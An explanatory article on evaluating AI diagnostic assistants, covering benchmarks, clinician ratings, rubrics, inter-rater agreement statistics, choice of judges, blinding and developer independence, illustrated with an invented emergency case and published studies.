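# Clinician evaluation of AI diagnostic assistants: who should judge their answers, and by which measures

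## What is evaluated, and how the scoring works

A diagnostic assistant is a system built on a language model that takes a description of a patient and proposes diagnoses, tests or next steps. Doctors consult these systems for a second opinion, patients describe their symptoms to them directly, and hospitals have to decide which ones to allow on their wards. Evaluating an assistant means finding out whether its proposals are good enough to use in patient care. Software can do much of this work. Clinicians, meaning trained health professionals who treat patients, do another part at far greater cost, and researchers still disagree about how much of the evaluation requires clinicians.

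### One case from start to finish

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man comes to an emergency department with breathlessness that began that morning and a sharp pain when he breathes in. He had a knee replaced two weeks ago, his left calf is swollen, and his pulse is 112. An evaluator gives this description to the assistant, which returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings: pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), pneumonia, and heart attack. The assistant also returns a plan, which is a D-dimer blood test, then a CT scan of the lung arteries if the test is positive, then an anticoagulant if the scan shows a clot.

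The list is right, but the plan has two faults. A normal D-dimer does not rule out a clot in a man with this many signs of one, so he should go straight to the scan. The plan also has an omission, which is a needed question that the output leaves out. The missing question is about bleeding, which matters before anyone gives an anticoagulant to a patient who has just had surgery. Whether an evaluation catches either fault depends on choices the evaluator makes before scoring starts.

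One choice in designing an evaluation is which cases to use, and hospital records are less tidy than written vignettes. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) used ten real cases drawn at random from the neurology service of Lausanne University Hospital. Six models received each patient's history, consultation notes, laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. The discharge letters were withheld so that the models would approach each case as a doctor would before the diagnosis was settled.

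The evaluator next needs a reference answer, the diagnosis or response that counts as correct. The output for the invented man earns full marks if the reference is just "pulmonary embolism", but loses marks for the D-dimer if the reference is a complete management plan. The evaluator also has to choose a judge, which may be a clinician, a panel of clinicians, another language model or a few lines of code that compare text, and set the criteria for judging. The Lausanne team used three board-certified clinicians, who independently scored every output from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The seven criteria were the accuracy of the diagnosis and of the treatment, the safety of each, the relevance of the suggested tests, the logic of the reasoning, and the structure of the text.

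Last, the evaluator needs a measure that sums up many cases in one number. It could be the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place or among the top three, the mean rating, or the share of outputs that contain a dangerous error. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For example, an assistant that names the right disease in nine cases of ten but gives lethal advice in the tenth can rank above a more cautious rival on accuracy and below it on safety. In Lausanne the measure hardly mattered, because no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. Those models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines (8 to 24 billion parameters), so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

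### Four ways of scoring

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, by Garcia, Sidulova and Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), sorts evaluation methods into benchmarks, human experts and models that act as evaluators. According to the paper, benchmarks scale best, and human experts come closest to what matters in a clinic. Benchmarks include two rather different techniques, exam questions and text comparison, so this section treats them separately and counts four methods.

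Exam questions come with an answer key. The invented man's case becomes a paragraph that ends "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", followed by four options, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the keyed letter. The standard set is MedQA, whose test portion holds 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Scoring needs no judgement, and in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, by Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), running the most accurate model on the whole test cost about a dollar at the prices they recorded. But the D-dimer mistake can't show up, because the model isn't asked for a plan. As Freyer and colleagues point out, the model also gets a list of candidate diagnoses that a doctor would first have to think of.

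A text-overlap metric compares the output's wording or meaning with that of a reference text. ROUGE, the most common in this literature, measures the fraction of the reference's word sequences that also appear in the output, so a score of 1 means the output reproduced all of them. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead, which lets synonyms count. Suppose the doctor who treated the invented man wrote "PE. CTPA. LMWH.", shorthand for the clot, the scan and a type of heparin. The assistant spelled out all three terms, so its answer shares no words with the note and gets a ROUGE score of zero. Xu and colleagues found this problem in real notes and had clinicians evaluate their diagnostic task. Automatic scores also fail in less obvious ways.

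In clinician ratings, a trained reader answers a set of questions about the output using a scale. A physician might give the invented output 5 for its diagnosis and 2 for the safety of its plan, or might compare two outputs side by side and choose the better one. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies published up to February 2024 and found 17 different dimensions of evaluation across them, from accuracy and currency to empathy, bias and trust. Clinical decision support was the most common application, at about 32%. A rater who knows the guideline and is paying attention can notice the problem with the D-dimer. Ratings are slow and expensive, and two raters may give different marks.

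A rubric breaks that judgement into a list of criteria, often with points attached. For the invented man, a physician might award five points for putting pulmonary embolism first, five for sending him straight to the scan and three for asking about bleeding. The output then earns 5 of 13 points, or 38%, whereas it got full marks on the exam and zero on ROUGE. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, can then check the written criteria one at a time across thousands of outputs. In 2024 Tam and colleagues called the use of language models to evaluate language models problematic and expected human assessment to remain the gold standard for the near future. Garcia and colleagues see model judges as a complement to clinicians where safety is at stake, and warn that any error the judge makes carries over into the evaluation of the system being tested.

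How convincing a model judge is depends on how much it has to decide. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to mark free-text answers to exam questions, with the same fixed rubric for every model tested. An outside expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and agreed with 49. That is a good result on an easy task, since the judge only had to say whether an answer matched a key it could see.

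### From exam accuracy to rubrics

Early evaluations measured little besides exam accuracy. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. They also had clinicians review the model's long answers to health questions that the public asks, which was less common at the time. The clinicians found only 61.9% of those answers in line with scientific consensus and judged 29.7% potentially harmful, problems that the exam score did not show.

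The scales those clinicians used became a model for later work. The preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), lists twelve questions for the rater:

- how the answer relates to scientific and clinical consensus;
- how severe any harm could be, and how likely (two questions);
- whether the answer shows correct comprehension, correct recall of knowledge and correct reasoning (three questions);
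- whether it shows incorrect comprehension, recall or reasoning (three more, because a long answer can contain both);
- whether it includes content it should not;
- whether it leaves out content it should not;
- whether any of it would be wrong or inapplicable for a particular group of patients.

The Google team extended an earlier scheme through focus groups and interviews with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India. Three clinicians then rated 25 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset, and the team rewrote the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. The severity scale, adapted from one that American hospitals use to report incidents, runs from no harm to death. The team did not use an overlap metric because many of the existing reference answers came from librarians or automated tools, which made them a poor standard for a doctor's answer.

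For the main comparison, nine clinicians rated answers to 140 questions without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them. Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM tuned on 40 examples that clinicians had written or approved, did far better than Flan-PaLM. The raters found 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers in line with consensus and 5.9% potentially harmful, compared with 92.9% and 5.7% of clinicians' answers. Tuning cut the share of answers with something important missing from about 47% to 15%, but slightly raised the share with inappropriate or incorrect content, from 16.1% to 18.7%, compared with 1.4% for clinicians. A single quality score would have hidden this trade-off, which was visible because raters answered separate questions about wrong and missing content. A weakness of the study is that only one clinician rated each answer, so nobody could tell how much a rating depended on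 who gave it.

The successor study only partly fixed this. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), three physicians rated each answer that the new model, Med-PaLM 2, gave to the 140 questions, and the team reported how far the raters agreed. The Med-PaLM and physician answers in the same comparison still had only one rating each. The study also added a side-by-side comparison on 1,066 questions, in which physicians chose between two unlabelled answers on nine criteria. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' answers on eight of the nine, all except inaccurate or irrelevant content. Length may have influenced their choices, since on the smaller question set the median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long and the median physician answer was 338. The questions were also about general health, and no rater in either study scored a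 differential diagnosis for a described patient.

In 2025, physicians began writing rubrics for individual cases, as in OpenAI's HealthBench. A case rubric specifies what to look for in an answer. Raters using the Med-PaLM scales have to work this out themselves, because they ask the same general questions of every answer, such as whether it omits anything it should include.

Exam scores meanwhile went on rising until they no longer told the leading models apart.

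| Date | Best MedQA result in the study | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

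In the October run, the top two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave 1,233 and 1,232 correct answers, and eleven of the fifteen language-model configurations scored between 94% and 97%. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that about half of their 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks did not separate the twelve models in their main comparison, because 47% were answered correctly by every model and 3.5% (107 questions) by none. On most of those 107, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. A newer model audited the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician checked that audit, which also faulted 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 doubtful questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, but the leading four have overlapping confidence intervals on every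 benchmark, and Nananukul and Kejriwal advise caution about differences of well under a point. Models have more room to improve on MedMCQA, drawn from Indian entrance exams, where the best model scored 83.8% against 90% for human experts.

A high exam score also depends on having answer options to choose from, which clinicians don't get with a patient. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three of the benchmarks, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop is surely an artefact, because some questions make no sense without their options (one asks for "the true statement" about a type of molar). But every model's accuracy fell by at least 24 points.

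### Measuring agreement between judges

Exam keys do not argue with one another. Clinicians do, so any study that relies on them has to report inter-rater agreement, how far judges give the same output the same score. The raw percentage is misleading by itself, because two judges who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

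Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each kept their own overall share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians each mark 100 outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 89 and both reject 1. Of the other 10, each physician rejects 5 that the other accepts. Observed agreement is 90%. Each physician accepted 94 outputs and rejected 6, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, which most readers would interpret as almost no agreement. The table compares this panel with two others that also agree on 90 of 100 outputs.

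| Both accept | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 10 | 0.887 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it appears when one outcome is very common or when a rater strongly favours one category. The main objection, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains, is that if two experts pass most cases because most cases deserve to pass, their kappa score does not reflect that they were right. Gwet's AC1, in the last column, estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories it uses 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of outputs accepted, and this value shrinks as the outputs become more uniform. Xu and colleagues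 reported AC1 in Lausanne because their clinicians' ratings were clustered together.

However, AC1 can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In the first row, at least one of the two physicians rejected each of 11 outputs, but both rejected only one. That is poor performance for a panel meant to find bad advice, yet the coefficient is 0.89. The safest course is to publish the counts next to whichever coefficient the study prefers, and to include enough faulty outputs for disagreements between judges to show.

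For scores on a numerical scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the judges or noise. It approaches 1 when the judges give each output almost the same score and the outputs differ clearly from one another. Unlike plain kappa, the ICC treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

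## Choosing the judges

High agreement means little if the judges lack the knowledge the question requires. Three heart specialists could give identical scores to a malaria treatment plan for a village clinic and all fail to notice that the clinic doesn't stock the drug. Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide what the scores should establish, then find people who can judge it.

### Matching the judge to the question

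The output for the invented 62-year-old with the suspected clot raises several questions at once, and different people are good at answering them.

| Judge | A question this judge can answer | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist (emergency or chest physician) | Is a D-dimer test the wrong first step for a man with this many signs of a clot? | What a small clinic can manage |
| Generalist | Does the list cover the likely causes outside the lungs? | Fine points of a specialist guideline |
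| Trainee doctor | Does the proposed diagnosis match the reference answer? | Judgement calls that no key settles |
| Nurse | Does the description contain enough to act on, and can ward staff carry out the plan? | Rare diagnoses |
| Pharmacist | Is the anticoagulant safe with his kidneys and his other drugs? | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Local clinician | Can this hospital scan him tonight? | Local habits that depart from the evidence |
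| Patient | Does he understand why he needs the scan, and what would he do next? | Whether the advice is correct |

Published studies often follow these rules of thumb. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, expert reviewers scored anonymised answers from models and early-career cardiologists to simulated emergencies in a heart catheterisation laboratory. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared one-sentence patient summaries from 99 emergency visits. Emergency clinicians routinely write summaries of this kind.

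Matching gets harder when the assistant's users work far from a teaching hospital. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, studied advice for community health workers in Rwanda, who provide frontline care with narrow training. In four districts, 101 of them recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. Six nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534, some because they lacked details a clinician would need to answer. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models then wrote answers.

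Six senior doctors from Rwanda judged a random sample, scoring answers against 11 criteria on a five-point scale. The team had adapted the criteria from the Med-PaLM questions with local stakeholders. One added criterion was whether the answer took account of regional, cultural and resource constraints in Rwanda. The final set had 506 questions, each with an answer from a clinician and one from each model. The doctors judged 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. The best model, Gemini-2, scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Four of the models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced no usable answers in Kinyarwanda, which an evaluation in English alone would not have shown.

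It is less clear how much the 0.83 points mean for a health worker. The evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. The general practitioners' short answers scored well for avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but badly for omissions (3.38). A health worker with a sick child in front of her might weigh brevity differently, but the health workers didn't rate the answers. The evaluators were also not much more senior than the general practitioners they rated. Evaluators needed at least three years of clinical experience, and the general practitioners had two to five. The same hospital director recruited both groups.

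### Patients and health-equity experts

Many assistants write for patients, so it makes sense to ask patients what they think, since a doctor can't judge for them whether an explanation made sense. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in language-model answers. In several of the reviewed studies, clinicians checked correctness and safety and found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors.

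The usual objection to patients as judges is that they can't check whether the advice is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with answers from GPT-3, an early language model, to real questions from a telemedicine forum. Four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. The researchers then chose 30 high-grade answers, 30 low-grade answers and 30 written by doctors, and showed each of about 100 online participants ten of the 90 without naming the source. Participants called 95% of the high-grade AI answers valid, 87% of the low-grade ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They therefore accepted low-grade AI answers about as often as doctors' answers, since the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

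These figures call for some caution. An answer counted as low-grade even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of those answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The participants were also imagining themselves as the patient. But the result is about readers more than about GPT-3, and *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that lay users often accept incomplete or misleading medical explanations from AI as evidence-based. A patient's mark for correctness mostly measures how convincing an answer is, which is useful to know, especially for answers that clinicians have marked as wrong.

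Clinicians can miss bias against groups of patients in a model's answers. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had three groups rate Med-PaLM 2's answers to 240 questions, some ordinary and some designed to draw out biased answers. The groups were 11 physicians, 9 health-equity experts with backgrounds such as epidemiology and social work, and 262 members of the American public. The physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity experts in 22.0%, and the public reported it more often than either.

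Across the EquityMedQA sets themselves, the physicians reported slightly more bias than the equity experts (14.1% against 12.6%), so the study doesn't support the conclusion that physicians missed two-thirds of the bias. There was also no reference answer for bias, so a higher rate could mean that raters were better at detecting bias or had a lower threshold for reporting it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that members of the public may have reported bias out of caution where a question required expertise.

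One smaller test used nine questions about known racial myths in medicine, which came closer to having right answers. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended kidney-function formulas that adjust for race, although newer recommended formulas do not. On these items, the equity experts were no more dependable than the physicians, though they did bring a different perspective. Haste may partly explain the missed errors, since the median time per item was about a minute in both groups.

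### How many judges per output

The skin-thickness answer also shows that an error can be missed when only one clinician judges each output. Suppose each clinician has a one in five chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. A single judge then misses it 80% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* judges notices it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three judges and 67% for five.

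Those extra judges help only if the evaluator acts on a single objection. Under a majority vote, the chance of flagging the error falls as the panel grows, from 20% with one judge to 10% with three and 6% with five. But if each judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, a panel of five that acts on any objection will flag about 23% of them. In Pfohl and colleagues' data, counting any vote likewise raised the reported rates of bias, and counting majorities lowered them. For rare and dangerous errors, it makes sense to let one objection trigger a second look and leave the decision to adjudication, a procedure for settling disagreements between judges.

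The Rwandan team used a version of this, splitting its six doctors into two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators scored every answer separately, then met to discuss any criterion on which they differed by more than one point. The team dropped from the analysis only 18 of the original 524 questions (about 3%), those the evaluators couldn't settle. But the questions two doctors can't agree on after discussion may be the ones a health worker most needs help with.

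Cost usually determines the number of judges. The Rwandan evaluators earned US$9.17 per question-answer pair. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking the answers to one question per working day from each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over US$13 million a year. In the EquityMedQA study, most answers outside the mixed set had one rater from each professional group, because rating everything several times was not feasible.

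*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026), a study of primary care, relied more heavily on single judges. It compared Doctorina, a commercial assistant for patients, with eight physicians and four general-purpose models on 150 invented Polish-language cases. Resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, judged the outputs of Doctorina and the eight physicians. The protocol called for one primary evaluator per output, who could pass uncertain cases to a senior doctor. The study's records don't show how many residents took part or which outputs each one judged, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement.

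Four other reviewers judged the general-purpose models later, taking 104, 26, 15 and 5 of the cases, so one person judged 69% of them. Each case had the same reviewer for all four models, which makes the comparison among those models fairer. But if the main reviewer was stricter or more lenient than the residents, every comparison between Doctorina and the four models is skewed. Doctorina named the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and Kimi K3, the best of the four on this measure, in 78.7%, a gap that a modest difference in strictness could produce. Doctorina's 25-point lead over the physicians, who scored 57.0%, is less vulnerable to this problem because the same pool judged both. The same reviewers also rated treatment plans from "excellent" to "very poor", which depends more on personal judgment than matching a diagnosis to a reference does.

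### What the judges know before they score

Invented cases come with a reference answer, but for real patients someone often has to work it out from the record. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026) for 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. OpenAI's o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two internal medicine physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis at three moments: triage by a nurse, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. They worked only from the information recorded for those moments.

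The two judges, also senior internal medicine physicians, saw much more. According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which covered 79 cases, each judge read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and independently wrote down a final diagnosis. The two then met to settle their differences before grading the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the final diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). They gave the same score to 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51) and resolved the rest by discussion. The table gives the share of cases in which each list scored 4 or 5 in the published study.

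| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The judges committed to a diagnosis before they read any list, so a plausible suggestion from o1 could not shift their view. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. Committing first takes time, and when several answers are defensible, it may make judges unfair to the ones they didn't choose. That risk is smaller when the record contains test results and follow-up visits that settle the diagnosis.

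Reading the full record has a drawback too, because it gives the judge hindsight. Suppose the invented man's scan had shown an unsuspected lung cancer and no clot. The assistant's list would score close to 0 on the Bond scale, although putting pulmonary embolism first was right on that morning's evidence and the scan would have found the tumour. The full record suits a judge asked whether the diagnosis was correct, but a judge asked whether the plan was safe should first see only the information the assistant was given. An evaluator can do both by collecting the safety rating before showing the judge the full record.

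The choice of patients and judges also limits the emergency result. All the patients had been admitted, so the study can't show how o1 does with patients who are sent home, some of them wrongly. The judges scored lists of diagnoses, whereas emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for this reason. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objecting to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions. Emergency physicians would be the natural judges of those decisions.

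### Blinding

Judges who know which answers came from an AI may let that knowledge affect their ratings. Shekar and colleagues looked for this effect in a side experiment. Three physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference. The contrast could partly reflect who was in each group, since the groups were made up of different people and one had only three. It is still enough reason to hide the source where practical.

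Hiding whether a model or a doctor wrote a response takes more than removing a name, because models and doctors write differently. The emergency study used software to extract the diagnoses from each response, then had a language model running on the team's own computers spell out abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". Each response became a ranked list of at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error, in which the software had turned a differential diagnosis into a list of follow-up tests.

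The team also asked the judges to guess the source of each list, a simple check that more studies could copy. One judge guessed correctly 15.2% of the time and answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time, while the other's figures were 3.1% and 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and for most lists it clearly did. But if both percentages are shares of all the lists, the first judge guessed wrong on only about 1% of them. More than nine in ten of this judge's guesses were then correct, compared with about five in ten expected by chance. Something still revealed the source of roughly one list in seven. Repeating the analysis without those lists would show whether this affected the scores.

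Blinding of this kind also removes much of what a doctor would read in practice. The judges never saw o1's explanations, so they couldn't penalise a correct diagnosis that rested on bad reasoning, or credit a warning next to a wrong one. Judges of management plans and advice to patients need to see the wording, because it is part of what they are assessing. Rutunda and colleagues had their evaluators read full answers, and their main text does not report whether the evaluators knew who had written them. Even without labels, the evaluators may have been able to tell, because the clinicians' answers were much shorter. In the Doctorina comparison, the reviewers could see the source of every output.

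### Independence from the developer

Even a blinded judge works with cases, reference answers and instructions that someone else chose. Both judges in the emergency study were co-authors, and one was a senior author, so they had a stake in the experiment. They worked at the hospital, not at OpenAI, so they had no obvious stake in the product. By contrast, Google funded the EquityMedQA study, employed most of its authors and had built the model under test. The study still reported unflattering results, and the team released the questions, answers and ratings so that outsiders could check them.

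The Doctorina comparison left more decisions to the developer. Its authors include the company's co-founder and its clinical lead. The company had run its assistant on the cases four times, and two runs were excluded because its development lead identified them as coming from the wrong version of the software. Of the remaining two, the team used the one with fewer technical failures for its main result. It also chose its main outcomes after the fact, because the reviewers' records didn't contain what the original protocol had called for. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable, and in the other eligible run the assistant led the physicians by almost as much (23.7 points). An outside evaluator with the protocol and all four runs could have made the same decisions without raising the question of whether the company's interests had influenced them.

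The evaluation in *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) was even less independent of the developer. All six authors work for the company that makes Doctorina, the assistant they tested on 254 synthetic cases. Clinicians affiliated with the study team reviewed the cases and the scoring framework without blinding. Doctorina reached 91.3% accuracy on diagnosis, against 86.6% for GPT-5, but the GPT-5 setup was deliberately restricted and averaged less than one exchange with the simulated patient per case, compared with almost twelve for Doctorina. Kozlova and colleagues state that the review was not an independent clinical validation and that the results do not establish general superiority over GPT-5.

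## How far clinicians agree with one another

Even well-chosen, blinded and independent clinicians give different verdicts on the same output, which limits how certain any score based on those verdicts can be. Suppose two physicians each judge the same 100 answers from an assistant. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they disagree on the other 20. The assistant's score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whose verdict counts for each disputed answer, so a rival that scores four points higher may be no better. The disagreement also limits how well any other judge can appear to do when measured against these physicians. On each disputed answer, that judge must contradict one of them, so the judge's average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

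An evaluator's options depend on why clinicians disagree. Some judges may be stricter than others, the criteria may be vague, the case may leave out an important fact, or medicine may have no settled answer.

### Strict and lenient judges

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark with physician-written criteria, includes enough physician judgements to separate some of these causes. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians said yes 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two judges who said yes at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so the actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

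Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the verdicts by source. Variance measures how widely the verdicts spread around their average when yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of it. A physician who is stricter than average by a typical amount passes about 69% of answers instead of 76%. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are much harder to meet than others. Neither accounts for the remaining 81.8%.

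Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as case-by-case disagreement. Two physicians can be equally strict overall and still pass different answers, and one physician might grade the same answer differently on another day. However, the model has no term for the individual answer, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of judges disagree. Using this to correct the estimate roughly, disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or around 60%, which is still far more than differences in strictness account for.

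An evaluator therefore gains little by replacing strict or lenient judges. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. This doesn't show that the physicians were equally good, since a judge who passed a random 76% of answers would look average in strictness. Strictness matters more when one person does most of the judging, as in the Doctorina comparison, because it affects every answer that person judges, whereas case-by-case disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of answers.

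Rewriting the criteria looks only slightly more promising for reducing disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed about it. Criteria that call for a value judgement drew more disagreement than factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variance in disagreement.

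Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as those who didn't, but this result is weak because the data don't include physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation, then gave each physician the most common specialty among the conversations that physician had graded. On average, that specialty covered only about 42% of the physician's cases. A cardiologist who graded mostly general questions would count as a family doctor, and Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

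### Missing context and borderline answers

In a separate exercise, HealthBench physicians labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty is the kind that a further question or a clearer description would remove. Irreducible uncertainty remains even with full information, because the medical evidence is unsettled. Among 8,526 cases with these labels, physicians disagreed on 13.2% of those with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only irreducible uncertainty and 28.0% of those with any reducible uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty thus multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while irreducible uncertainty alone made no detectable difference.

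The invented man with the suspected clot shows how this could happen. Patients usually take an anticoagulant for a while after a knee replacement, but his description omits whether he still does. Physicians who assume he does may fail a plan that adds a second one, while those who assume he has stopped may pass it. But if his scan showed a single tiny clot, and specialists disagreed about whether such clots need treatment, two judges with opposite views could still agree that an answer explaining both options is a good one.

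Physicians also disagree most about borderline answers. In HealthBench, they split on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below 50%. The fitted curve for disagreement falls again towards the worst answers, so physicians tend to agree on what is clearly good or clearly bad. This pattern is partly circular, because the pass rate is calculated from the same verdicts, and two physicians who split produce a pass rate of 50% by definition. The pattern was weaker but remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case from the estimate of its own quality.

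*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), had similar results. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same 2,750 answers, each against 30 yes-or-no criteria, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and reaches 1 when the groups agree completely. It ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the gap came from a minority of cases with very low agreement. Many of these answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to call an ambulance or return for a check-up, and physicians differed on whether to give credit for it. The groups also used different numbers of annotators for each model, so some of the variation may come from the annotators rather than the answers.

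### How much the task matters

HealthBench physicians differed little in overall strictness, but clinicians can differ widely in accuracy. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) measured this in a Portuguese study, *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*. Eight clinicians read 30 invented outpatient notes and put each patient into one of three categories of cardiovascular risk. European guidelines use a formula called SCORE2 to categorize most patients and assign fixed categories to some others, such as people who already have arterial disease. Three senior cardiologists decided the reference categories. They initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 patients and settled those by discussion.

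Ferreira Santos and colleagues compared each clinician with this reference using weighted kappa, which penalises an error of two categories more than an error of one. The eight results ranged from 0.15, little better than chance, to 0.93, close to perfect. Pooling all 240 ratings gave 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.67). These results are compatible with the small effect of physician identity in HealthBench, because a clinician can put the right number of patients into each category and still pick the wrong patients.

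For a task like this one, the choice of judge and the judge's tools both matter a great deal. Ferreira Santos and colleagues also tested language models on the same notes. When they entered the patient data that the models had extracted into a spreadsheet containing the formula, weighted kappa rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for the patients the formula covers. They didn't repeat this with the clinicians' readings. If clinicians also make mistakes in the calculation, giving them a calculator would cost less than hiring more of them.

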